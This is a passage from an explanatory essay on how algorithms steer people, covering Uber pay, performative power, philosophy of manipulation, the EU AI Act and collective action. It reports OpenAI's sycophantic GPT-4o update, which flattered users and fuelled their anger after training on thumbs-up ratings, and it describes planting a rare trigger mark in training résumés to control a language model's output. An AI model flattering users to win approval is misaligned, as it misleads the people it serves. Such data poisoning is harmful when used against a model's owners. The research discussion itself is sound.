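The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, in real terms and before costs such as fuel and insurance. They imply that drivers spent roughly 60% of their working time on jobs before the change and 53% after it. If that share had stayed at 60%, pay including waiting would have dropped only to about £21.50, so longer waits account for around four-fifths of the fall. Drivers who discussed the data with the researchers blamed an influx of new drivers. Extra drivers cost Uber very little because it doesn't pay them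 for waiting. Ordinary recruitment, rather than a pricing algorithm, could have caused much of the loss.

It may seem odd that Uber's income per hour rose by 38% while its mean share stayed the same. The explanation is that Uber now takes a larger share of expensive fares. Suppose it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £30 fare. The average of the two percentages is 25%, but Uber keeps £13 of the £40, compared with £10 under a flat 25%. (The 38% compares January 2020 to February 2022 with March 2023 to October 2024. Binns and colleagues don't mention adjusting it for inflation, which was high in between, so the real increase may be smaller.)

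Of 114 drivers with records for both full years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. But the study can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing. Binns and colleagues point out that passenger demand, traffic, the number of drivers and drivers' behaviour may have changed at the same time, and that people with complaints about Uber may have been more likely to volunteer their data. The University of Oxford's press release, *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* (2025), nevertheless stated that dynamic pricing "has led to" higher fares and lower earnings.

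TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) quotes an Uber spokesperson who did "not recognise the figures". The spokesperson added that UK drivers had earned over £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier, and that a weekly summary shows them how Uber divided the fares. The higher total doesn't contradict the study, because total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more people drive or the same people drive for longer. The weekly summary doesn't give Uber's share of any single trip.

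An American project, *FairFare* (2025), collected 76,625 rides from 45 drivers and found an overall take rate of 30%. It pools rides from 2017 to 2024, so it can't show the effect of a change in pricing. The project also notes that Uber acknowledges on its website that it tests prices in ways it doesn't describe, so drivers in different places may face different pay schedules without knowing it.

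### Accepting a poor offer

Suppose a driver earns an average of £16 an hour, including waiting time, and the app offers £8 for a 20-minute trip. If the driver refuses, a £12 trip of the same length will come up later. The later trip pays £4 more, but the driver's time is worth about 27p a minute, so refusing pays only if the wait is under 15 minutes. A platform that made drivers wait 20 minutes after a refusal would make the £8 trip their best choice without raising its fare.

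Some drivers suspect that Uber has a response rule that penalizes them for refusing jobs. One described turning down two jobs, getting no more offers, and deciding to accept the next one "whether it suits me or not". Binns and colleagues found that drivers whose hourly pay held up tended to accept more of their offers, though the difference wasn't large. A penalty for refusing could produce this pattern, but so could luck, since drivers who get better offers have less reason to refuse them. To tell whether accepting was the best response, we would need to know what would have happened if the same driver had refused.

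Drivers also need to know roughly what pay to expect. Binns and colleagues trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 variables, including distance and time of day, and tested them on trips from later years. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the model did no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score means it did worse. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023. The researchers conclude that what drivers had learned over the years may no longer have helped them.

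Other results in the same table make the collapse hard to interpret. A model trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 for 2023, and one trained on 2019 data scored 0.83 for 2024. Those scores would be surprising if the new pay were largely unrelated to the old. The −54 looks more like a problem with that model than a measure of how poorly drivers could predict their pay. A model trained on 2023 data also scored 0.89 for 2024, so the new schedule had patterns that someone could learn, at least with data pooled from many drivers.

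### Performative power

Records of what drivers did can't reveal what they would have done under a different algorithm. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turn that comparison into a measure of a platform's influence. For a platform with $n$ users, write $d_i(f)$ for the expected change in user $i$'s behaviour if the platform switched to algorithm $f$. The platform's performative power is

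$$P=\sup_{f}\;\frac{d_1(f)+d_2(f)+\dots+d_n(f)}{n},$$

where $f$ ranges over the algorithms the platform could use, and the investigator chooses how to measure the difference between two behaviours. In words, it is the average change in people's behaviour under whichever available algorithm would change it most.

Suppose a video site has two users, and a new ranking would lead one to watch ten more minutes of politics a day and the other ten fewer. Their combined viewing of politics stays the same, but each person's viewing changes by ten minutes, so the site's power is at least ten. The measure doesn't depend on whether the change is good for the users, or even for the site.

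Hardt and colleagues show that this power limits how much a firm can gain by steering. They compare training a model on past data with choosing one with people's reactions in mind. They prove that the first approach gives the firm a loss at most $4LP$ higher than the best version of the second, where $L$ is how sharply the firm's loss changes with people's behaviour. If $L$ is 1 and $P$ is 0.01, steering can lower the loss by no more than 0.04, so a firm with so little power might as well train on past data.

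In this model, a platform's power over people who respond optimally is limited by how much better it is for them than their best alternative. If a recommendation is worth £100 to a video maker and the best alternative is worth £70, the video maker will spend at most £30 on changes to get recommended. A platform that is no better than the alternative therefore has no power over them. A platform has the most power when it can set a different standard for each person, because it can then push everyone to their own limit.

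Researchers can measure a platform's performative power without knowing what the platform is trying to achieve, but they need a way to change what people see. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) did this without the platform's help by building a browser extension that rearranged search results at random before the page appeared. Eighty-five people used it for their ordinary searches between September 2023 and January 2024, and the researchers analysed 45,625 clicks, almost all on Google.

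When the extension swapped the first two results, the share of clicks that went to Google's top choice fell from 43% to 24%. Swapping the first and third results cut that share by 27 percentage points. Google's power over whether these users click on its top choice is therefore at least 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, since some other arrangement might have had a larger effect. The researchers recruited the participants personally, so the sample isn't representative. However, the European Commission reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in the UK, in the case in which it fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring Google's own shopping service.

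This is much stronger evidence of influence than the Uber records, because people were assigned an arrangement at random. It doesn't show whether they chose well. Google's top choice got more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension put them there, which suggests that Google's order contains useful information. If so, clicking on the first result is a sensible way to save time, and it goes wrong only when someone changes the order for a reason other than usefulness. The swap changes how easy the pages are to find and what people are likely to believe about them, but not the pages themselves, so this is partly influence through beliefs.

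### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

User feedback influenced both the training and the release. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so training made well-rated kinds of reply more likely. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user ratings can favour agreeable replies and probably made the problem worse.

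OpenAI then tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. The trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because, if people like being agreed with, a model that has learned to agree with them will do well in a test of what they like.

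The company had said much the same in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. The company conceded there that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

GPT-4o is a real-world counterpart to the simulations in which models learned to pander to users who rated them. As in most of those simulations, the evidence indicates that training taught the model to please people as they were. OpenAI's account includes no measurements of whether this changed users' decisions. It is also unclear what responding optimally would mean for someone rating a reply. A person who clicks thumbs-up on a reply they enjoyed is answering honestly. One click among millions has almost no effect on the replies that person gets later, although the clicks together helped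 change the assistant for everyone.

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's manner again in March 2026. Its announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), says the new version directly reflects user feedback. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Gets GPT-5.3 Instant Update With Less 'Cringe,' Fewer Hallucinations* (2026), the previous version could be overbearing, made unfounded assumptions about people's emotions and used phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." This time feedback helped to remove an irritating habit, so listening to users doesn't always make an assistant more flattering.

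Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update to Curb ChatGPT's Teaser-Style Follow-Ups* reports that OpenAI set out to reduce response endings such as "you'll never believe" after users complained that they were annoying and designed to keep people talking. If an assistant withholds something useful until the user sends another message, replying may well be the user's best choice, and the assistant would be steering the user through consequences on a very small scale. But the report doesn't establish that ChatGPT was withholding anything useful, that people sent more messages, or that training had rewarded the model for getting them to do so.

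### Which questions have answers

| Case | Did behaviour change? | Did the operator gain? | Did people respond optimally? | Did the algorithm learn to do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's dynamic pricing | Not measured separately | Probably, but the cause is uncertain | Unknown | Unknown |
| Rearranged search results | Yes | Not tested | Unknown | No, the researchers chose the changes |
| GPT-4o update | Unknown, apart from a good response in trials | Briefly at most | Unknown | Probably in part |
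| ChatGPT's teaser endings | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The third column of answers is empty because it depends on alternatives that people didn't take. To find out what happens after a refusal, Uber could randomly vary how long drivers wait for the next offer. It would also need to know what drivers value besides money, such as finishing near home.

An investigator would need the system's objective and a record of its training to fill in the last column. Ideally they would also retrain the system without the suspect signal and see whether the behaviour disappeared, much as Kasirzadeh and Evans compared their recommender with one that couldn't change its users. OpenAI had the access to do this for GPT-4o, but it published an early assessment of an update that had changed several things at once.

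## Whether steering an optimal responder is manipulation

The bar game has none of the gaps that make platforms hard to judge, but two people who knew everything about it could still disagree about whether the machine manipulated its participants, because philosophers don't agree on what manipulation is. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses or undermines reasoning, as trickery, or as pressure.

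### Steering people who reason well

The best argument that the machine doesn't manipulate people is that it leaves their reasoning alone. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, "does not interfere with a person's options" but perverts how the person decides or forms preferences. The bar machine changes people's options, since it changes what each mouse position leads to, but it doesn't change how they choose between positions. Massimo Renzo's more recent account supports the same conclusion. He argues that a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that they fall short. The participants' reason for moving the mouse is to keep the bar small, and someone who finds its lowest reachable height hasn't fallen short. On this view the machine sets incentives, as an employer or a road toll does, and any complaint should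 be about the terms it sets.

In ordinary speech, however, at least some influence through consequences counts as manipulation. Among the tactics that people commonly call manipulation, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists making it clear that you will sulk or end a friendship if the other person doesn't do what you want. A friend who faces this response rule, and who cares more about the friendship than about the disputed choice, does best to give in and may fully understand the tactic.

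Robert Noggle has tried to explain such cases without giving up the link between manipulation and error. In his account, pressure is manipulative when it gets people to act against their own better judgement. A friend who gives in because the sulking has worn them down is manipulated, but a friend who calmly decides that the friendship matters more is not. Like the calm friend, the participant in the bar task does not act against their better judgement, so in Noggle's account they are not manipulated.

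If the machine isn't manipulating people, it might be coercing them. Philosophers often distinguish coercion from milder pressure by its strength. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, for example, reserve the word for incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist. That standard is sensible for real people, but a perfect optimiser never resists any incentive, however small. Under the rule that steers people to the machine's optimum, moving from 0 to −0.133 raises the person's cost only from 0.096 to 0.103, and that is enough to keep an optimal person at 0. We therefore can't infer from obedience how strong the pressure was. Allen Wood's definition is more useful here, because it depends on whether the person has only one acceptable option left. The participant has many positions where the bar is almost equally short, so the bar machine isn't coercive.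 A ride-hailing driver with rent to pay may not have as many acceptable options.

### Hidden influence and indifference

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, make the best case that the machine is manipulating the person. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation by AI similarly, as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that the user can't see.

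The machine that compares slopes fits both definitions well. Participants can't see its number or its goal, and they don't know that it learns from them. They would also struggle to find out. The machine applies its rule $m=Lh$ almost instantly, so within a trial the bar's height depends only on where the mouse is. If a suspicious participant holds the mouse still, the bar stays still, and if they go back to an earlier position, the earlier height returns. A bar with no machine behind it would behave in the same way. Only the small changes from one trial to the next could give the machine away. (A slowly adapting machine is easier to catch, because the bar keeps changing after the mouse has stopped.)

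However, it isn't clear that the steering depends on secrecy. Alan Strudler says that someone is manipulated if a chain of events changes their behaviour only because they are unaware of it. A single trial doesn't meet this condition, because knowing the rule wouldn't change where the participant does best. The whole session might meet it, since a participant who knew the machine was learning could deliberately respond badly to slopes they disliked. The machine may therefore need secrecy to learn its rule, though not to apply it.

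Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In one of his examples, a marketing expert sees advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She recognises that they are targeted, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also points out that if manipulation required secrecy, a salesman whose customer happened to see through his trick wouldn't have manipulated anyone, even though he did exactly what he would have done to a less alert customer. Governments might then conclude that they should educate the targets and leave the manipulators alone.

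In Klenk's own account, manipulators try to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. They may still care whether the person has good reasons. Parents may know, for example, that a child has an excellent reason to go to bed and still use whatever gets the child upstairs. Klenk first called the manipulator's attitude carelessness, but he now calls it indifference because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, the earlier word wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy.

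The bar is an honest display, and it does reveal a reason to stop at 0. But the machine chose its slope by comparing its own costs, not because the slope revealed that reason. It would just as readily have kept a slope that lowered those costs by confusing people. It therefore meets the second half of Klenk's definition, though it is debatable whether a program can try to get someone to do something. Klenk doubts that most AI systems can even aim to reveal reasons, in which case nearly all influence by machines could be manipulative.

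Strangely, the definition makes the employer's offer of £70 for a full day manipulative if the employer would have used a trick had it been cheaper, but not if a more scrupulous employer makes the same offer. Klenk accepts that a great many economic transactions will count as manipulative, because in his view manipulation isn't wrong by definition. On that view, calling the bar machine manipulative doesn't settle whether anyone should object to it.

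### Incentive, intent and covertness in the bar game

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that a definition of manipulation might include: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It discusses the problems with each and doesn't commit to one definition. Researchers can only guess at these features in most real systems, but they can check them fairly directly in the bar game.

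A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so improves its score in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by tracing the chain of causes from the system's behaviour to its score and checking whether it passes through a person. In the bar game it does, because the machine's behaviour affects where the person stops, and the machine's cost depends on the person's position. Every version of the machine therefore has the incentive, but not every version acts on it. In the experiment on speed, the machine calculates each step as if the mouse would stay where it is. Carroll and colleagues describe this approach as hiding an incentive from a system by making it optimise with a model in which its outputs don't affect people.

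Gradient descent on a cost may not be enough for intent. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Henry Ashton, one of the co-authors, has proposed a test that requires the system to foresee that its action will cause the result. The machine that compares slopes probably fails this test, because it extrapolates from two measurements of its own cost and makes no prediction about the person.

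The machine does better on a test based on work by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who define agents roughly as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. It passes because it raised or lowered its slope depending on where it started and which optimum the researchers gave it. Gradient descent is enough to meet this standard, as long as the cost it measures includes the effect of the person's response.

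In the experiment by Isa and colleagues, the machine also brought people close to its optimum at one adaptation rate, but each update ignored the person's reaction. It would have kept that rate even if the result had been worse for it. Two machines can therefore lead people to the same outcome when only one has adapted in order to do so. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* suggests a looser category, non-accidental influence, which would include the machine that compares slopes and would not require any claim about what it foresees.

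The machine that comes closest to foresight estimates how people react to its number, and it ended up lowering their cost and raising its own. So whether a machine plans around people is a poor guide to whether it will hurt them. Designers also remain responsible whatever we say about a system's intent, as Carroll and colleagues stress, and in this case the researchers built the machine to see whether it could steer people.

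Carroll and colleagues think that covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call influence persuasion if people know about it and agree to it, and coercion if people know about it but don't agree. The bar machine is covert by this measure, but it is hard to say whether a participant would have to know that a program is running, how it reacts, or how it learns before it stopped being covert. Asking people whether a machine influenced them isn't reliable, because the question can prompt them to say yes.

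### Harm compared with what?

Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. To apply this to the bar machine, we have to decide what the machine would have done instead. The person's cost is 0.096 at the machine's optimum, and theory predicts these costs for the alternatives.

| What the machine might have done instead | Person's cost | Effect of steering the person to the machine's optimum |
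|---|---|---|
| Held its number at −0.2 (Nash equilibrium) | 0.144 | 33% lower cost |
| Held its number at −0.08, its best fixed number | 0.108 | 11% lower cost |
| Held its number at 0 | 0.087 | 10% higher cost |
| Copied the person, so that the person led | 0.080 | 20% higher cost |
| Predicted the person's reactions | 0.060 | 60% higher cost |

Even the size of the harm depends on whether it is measured by the cost or by the bar's height. When a person goes from leading to the machine's optimum, their cost rises by about 20%, but the bar grows by only about 10% because its height is the square root of the cost.

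Chasnov and colleagues say the machine improves its cost "at the human's expense". This is right if we compare the end of the session with the beginning, when the machine was copying the person. In the repeat that began with a slope of 0, people also started with a lower cost than they have at the machine's optimum. But the researchers chose those starting rules. If they had begun by holding the number at −0.2, the same learning could have left people better off than when they started, even though the machine's final behavior would have been the same.

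The person's cost can't be calculated until something supplies the hidden number, so we can't make the neater comparison between the machine and no machine at all. Recommender systems raise the same problem. Carroll and colleagues ask whether having no recommender means showing random items, the newest items first, a competitor's recommendations or having no platform.

Someone defending a machine can nearly always think of a worse one to compare it with, so the choice of comparison should depend on what we want to judge. To find out whether the machine's learning hurt someone, we should compare the result with what the machine did before it learned. In the main experiment, this comparison shows that the learning did hurt them. To decide whether someone should put up with the machine at all, we should compare it with their outside option. The Nash equilibrium is a weaker choice for either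 purpose, because it describes what would happen if neither side could commit to anything, and nobody offered the participants that arrangement.

The experiment did participants no practical harm, since they got a flat fee, but that doesn't settle the moral question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers, if any, think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. For example, many people object to being tricked into eating even a healthy lunch.

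### Power over someone else's options

Another objection applies even if the machine deceives no one and leaves no one worse off. In the republican tradition of political thought, which Philip Pettit revived in *Republicanism* (1997), people are unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their choices. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never gives an unwelcome order. The slave is still unfree, because they can do as they like only if the master allows it.

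Pettit's idea of interference fits the bar game better than most definitions of manipulation do. It includes changing the payoffs of a person's options, and controlling which outcomes follow from which choices, with the intention of making the person worse off. Judging whether the machine actually makes the person worse off still raises the problem of the baseline, but its power to do so is easy to establish. The same kind of rule that leads the person to a cost of 0.096 could lead them to 0.276, and nothing they do with the mouse can stop the machine from switching.

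On this view, a machine that steers people isn't harmless even when they like the outcome. An exoskeleton company could reduce its customers' effort for years and then change the software to suit itself. The customers would have depended on its goodwill the whole time. A republican would make the same complaint about a company that can rewrite drivers' pay schedules without explaining them, even in a week when pay goes up.

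Republicans object only to unchecked power. This is their answer to the criticism that the objection would apply to every shop that can change its prices and every employer that can change what it offers for a day's work. A shop's customers can go elsewhere, and voters can remove a government that sets a tax they dislike. The participants in the bar task had no say over the rule, but they had volunteered for a short study and had almost nothing at stake, so the objection has little force against the experiment. It has much more force against a platform that people rely on for their income. There it explains, as the other accounts do not, why people might resent an arrangement that they fully understand and respond to optimally.

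### What European law covers

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative AI systems that meet three conditions. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It must, by design or in effect, distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made. And this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

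The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out how the Commission interprets the ban. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, these guidelines aren't binding, so the courts ultimately decide how to interpret the ban.

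The Act would not prohibit the bar experiment. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a system reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. A slightly taller bar also isn't a significant harm. It is harder to say how the Act would apply if a company used the same method on its customers or workers.

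The first part of the ban could cover a system that learned to steer people by trial and error. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the target as AI that subtly manipulates people's actions without their noticing, and says that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. This makes it unclear what the word "purposefully" adds. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written while the Act was still a draft, proposed interpreting the word in terms of incentive, intent and covertness, using intent to distinguish a systematic pattern from a chance result. It also warned that covertness is only a proxy for manipulation and can mislead.

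The second part may leave someone who responds optimally unprotected. Suppose the ride-hailing app in the earlier example, which makes drivers wait 20 minutes if they refuse an £8 trip, operates in an EU country. If the £12 trip would normally have come up after five minutes, refusing would have left the driver £2.67 better off, but the penalty makes accepting the better choice.

If the app keeps this penalty secret, it arguably impairs the driver's ability to make an informed decision. A driver who has learned from experience that refusing leaves them worse off has chosen correctly, but they don't know why refusing has that effect, and they can't complain about a rule they have never seen. The company could reply that the driver knows everything that matters to the choice, and a court might accept either argument.

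Suppose the app announces the penalty in large type. The driver makes a fully informed decision to take the £8 trip and is still £2.67 worse off than without the penalty. Article 5(1)(a) seems not to apply, because nothing has impaired the driver's ability to decide. On the most natural reading, the ban covers some steering of people who respond optimally when the steering depends on concealment, but it doesn't cover rigged consequences that everyone can see. A company could then comply by publishing its rule, without changing the rule or what people do in response.

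Under the third part, a court would have to decide how to add up small losses. Five such offers a day over 200 working days would cost the driver about £2,700 a year. According to the Act's preamble, significant harm can accumulate over time, so the small size of each loss wouldn't be a complete defence. But the court would also have to choose a baseline for measuring the loss, and the company would probably propose what the driver would earn without the app.

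Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again if this distorts behaviour and causes significant harm. Unlike (a), it doesn't mention informed decisions, so a driver in debt who understands the penalty but can't afford to refuse might have a better claim under (b), unless the courts decide that only an impaired decision can count as distorted behaviour.

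Consumer law addresses pressure more directly. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans aggressive practices that significantly impair a consumer's freedom of choice, and requires courts to consider whether a trader has put disproportionate obstacles in the way of cancelling a contract. An assistant that did poor work for subscribers who said they planned to leave would resemble such an obstacle more than it would the usual examples of AI manipulation. But the directive protects only consumers, so it wouldn't help the driver.

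In its 2026 work programme, the European Commission planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of the year, dealing with manipulative design among other things. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has gone further by proposing a legal right against manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also applies it to "sludge", which means deliberately making an action harder than necessary to discourage people from choosing it. A rule against sludge could cover the 20-minute wait even if the app announced it.

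## What can protect the person

A machine can steer someone only if it keeps to a rule that matters to them, they respond optimally to that rule, and they keep interacting with the machine. If the machine learns its rule by trial and error, their responses must also lead it to the right rule. A safeguard has to break at least one of these conditions, and telling people that a machine is steering them doesn't necessarily break any.

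### Knowing the rule

Suppose a participant in the bar game learns everything about a machine that has settled on the rule $m=\tfrac{5}{11}h$. They still can't do better than 0, the position the machine steers them to, because moving in either direction raises their cost.

Knowing how the machine learns is more useful. Suppose the machine is still comparing slopes, and tries 1 and then 1.1. A person who responds optimally goes to 0.2 and then to 0.228. The machine's cost rises from 0.020 to 0.026, so it lowers the slope to 0.88. A person who expects this can go to 0.25 in the first trial instead. This raises their own cost only from 0.080 to 0.081, but raises the machine's from 0.020 to 0.031. The machine's cost is now lower at the steeper slope, so it raises the slope to 1.10. In the next pair of trials, the person can lower their cost to about 0.074, compared with 0.086 if they had responded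 optimally.

In principle, a participant could continue until the slope reached 7. The rule would then pass through (0.1, 0.7), where the bar vanishes. But Chasnov and colleagues hid the machine's number, so we can't tell from their experiments how many people would work this out if someone explained the procedure to them. More information may not help. In the display experiment by Isa and colleagues, participants who saw more about their costs ended up closer to the Nash equilibrium, which was worse for them.

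### The regress of reasoning

Someone who misleads the machine in this way reasons one level higher than the machine. A person who expects the machine to copy them does better than one who treats its number as fixed. A machine that learns how people respond to its rule takes back part of that gain, but a person who anticipates this learning can distort what it learns. The machine's designers could then program it to account for distorted responses, the person could adjust for that, and so on.

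Chasnov and colleagues point out that the machine could in theory keep going one level higher than the person. Game theorists have known about this infinite regress since the 1960s. The regress can end, as it does in the bar game when each player keeps revising its estimate of how the other reacts. The revisions shrink, and the players converge on the consistent equilibrium.

The researchers didn't observe an endless regress, possibly because people and machines both have limited computing resources. Their experiment also made one unlikely, since participants had little time and nothing at stake, and the machine couldn't switch to a more sophisticated way of learning. People whose income depended on the outcome might try harder to understand the machine.

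There is some evidence that deeper reasoning helps. In a game designed by Griessinger and colleagues, where one role is harder than the other, most people's choices best fitted a model in which they consider how their own moves influence their opponent. People in the harder role whose choices fitted this kind of model better stayed closer to equilibrium and lost by less, mainly because their opponents earned less; they didn't earn significantly more themselves. But the researchers inferred how deeply people reasoned from the same choices that determined their earnings, so this correlation doesn't show that teaching someone to reason more deeply would protect them.

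### Staying put

A person can also protect themselves without reasoning about the machine at all. The machine that compares slopes learns from how people's positions change when its slope changes. If someone keeps the mouse at 0.2 whatever the slope, the machine's cost is

$$0.04\left(\tfrac12L^2-L+1\right),$$

which is lowest at $L=1$, the copying rule. A participant who finds 0.2 in the first trial and returns to it every time therefore stops the machine from learning to steer them. If it tests slopes 0.1 apart, its slope drifts only to about 0.95, and the person's cost stays below 0.083. The participants in the experiment were easier to steer because they kept looking for something better.

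Starting late is much worse for the person. Once the slope has reached $\tfrac{5}{11}$, moving to 0.2 and staying there raises their cost from 0.096 to 0.112. The machine slowly raises its slope again, but their cost takes about eight pairs of trials to fall below 0.096, and they need about twenty pairs to make up the initial loss. The experiment lasted ten pairs. If the machine has stopped learning, they never make up the loss.

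If the person could see the machine's number, they could commit to a response rule of their own. With

$$h=0.1+1.2(m-0.7),$$

a machine that took the rule as given would do best by choosing 0.7, and the bar would vanish. Showing people the machine's number could therefore protect them even where explaining its rule wouldn't. The danger is that neither side gives way. If the machine sticks to $m=\tfrac{5}{11}h$ while the person follows this rule, the mouse ends up at the left edge of the window, with a cost of 0.49 for the person and 0.65 for the machine.

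All of this follows from the cost functions and the machine's procedure. An experiment could test it by paying participants according to the height of the bar and telling some of them how the machine learns.

### Refusing and leaving

Refusal leaves both the person and the machine worse off. Under the rule $m=\tfrac{5}{11}h$, the machine loses about 1.6 units for each unit the person loses by moving away from 0. The students who refused to cooperate with extortionate programs accepted a similar trade. Refusing protects the person only if the machine, or whoever runs it, will respond by improving the terms.

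A person can leave without changing the machine's behaviour, but how much this protects them depends on their best alternative. *Decreasing Wages in Gig Economy* (2024) models two ride-hailing platforms that compete for the same drivers. Competition should raise pay significantly, but the paper notes that pay has stayed low while the platforms have formed a stable duopoly. Leaving one platform does little to protect a driver if the other pays no better.

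### Acting together

A single driver or user contributes so little of a platform's data that their actions are unlikely to change its rule, but a group can be large enough to change it. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies how large the group has to be.

In their main example, a firm trains a classifier to label freelancers' résumés with skills. Members of the group put an unusual mark in their résumés and, if they can, change the label to the one they want the classifier to learn. The group succeeds if the classifier then gives that label to résumés with the mark. Let $q$ be the share of ordinary résumés that already have the mark, and let $d$ be the largest gap, among those résumés, between the probability of the likeliest label and that of the desired one. If the firm uses the best possible classifier for its data, the group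 can achieve a success rate of $S$ when its share of the population is

$$\alpha=\frac{dq}{1-S+dq}.$$

If one résumé in a thousand already has the mark and $d$ is at its maximum of 1, a group of about 1% of the population is enough for a 90% success rate. If only one résumé in 100,000 has the mark, a group of about 0.01% is enough. The group can be smaller when the mark is rarer because the classifier has less evidence against the label the group has chosen.

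Hardt and colleagues tested this by training a small language model more than 2,000 times on résumés from a platform for freelancers. The group marked its résumés with an obscure dash after every 20 words. When it could change both text and labels, it reliably controlled the model's output with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés. When it could change only the text, it needed about 10% of the résumés with the desired label, or between 1% and 5% of all résumés, depending on the skill. Even then, it could get the skill onto the model's list but couldn't reliably make it the top prediction. Changing only the text is probably the more realistic case, since workers usually don't control the labels a platform assigns.

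A better-trained model was easier for the group to influence. Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues found in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* that a group's success depends heavily on how the firm trains its model. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies firms that use privacy-preserving training. Such training limits how much any one person's data can affect the model, so it could also make the model harder for a group to influence.

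*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) studies a group of fans who add an artist's song at carefully chosen places in their playlists. The strategy was tested on a recommender model that a major streaming company had released, but not on the company's live service. With less than 0.01% of the training data, fans could get a song up to 40 times as many recommendations as songs that appeared about equally often in training. Recommendations of other songs hardly changed.

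The harder problem may be getting people to join. Suppose success is worth £100 to each worker, joining takes £20 worth of effort, and people who stay out still get half the benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if the group is large enough to achieve at least 40% of its goal. Below that size, everyone does better by leaving the work to others. Hardt and colleagues show this with a simple model. There may also be several groups with different aims. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on a group's influence that the group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others.

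In the #DeclineNow campaign, couriers for DoorDash, an American food delivery platform, agreed to turn down orders below a certain pay. DoorDash offers a declined order to another courier for slightly more. Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers’ #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay* reports that the campaign's Facebook group had more than 26,000 members and that, by their own account, the campaign was significantly raising their average pay per order. Joint refusal works better when more couriers take part. Suppose an order starts at £4, rises by 50p with each refusal, and goes to couriers in random order. It has to be refused four times to reach £6. This happens 6% of the time if half the couriers take part, and 66% of the time if 90% do.

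Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Decline Now*, model the campaign and find that it is less effective when the oversupply of workers is larger. Each courier who refuses an order risks missing out, so platforms benefit from having many idle couriers. Sigg and colleagues suggest organising in shifts to reduce the oversupply. Lindsey Cameron, interviewed in Marketplace's *What if gig workers could train the algorithms that determine their pay*, thinks the tactic can work, particularly in very small areas.

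Some workers can't organise this way. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) found little collective action among warehouse workers under algorithmic management, and suggests that the company's close monitoring and obstruction of unions may be one reason. Law can help. According to *The Tip of the Spear* (2026), recent American laws have given hundreds of thousands of Uber and Lyft drivers collective bargaining rights. Bargaining lets drivers negotiate the rule itself instead of trying to influence it through their data. But Binns and colleagues warn that better pay for Uber drivers could raise fares, and that reducing the oversupply of drivers could leave some without work.

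### A machine that searches for the person's optimum

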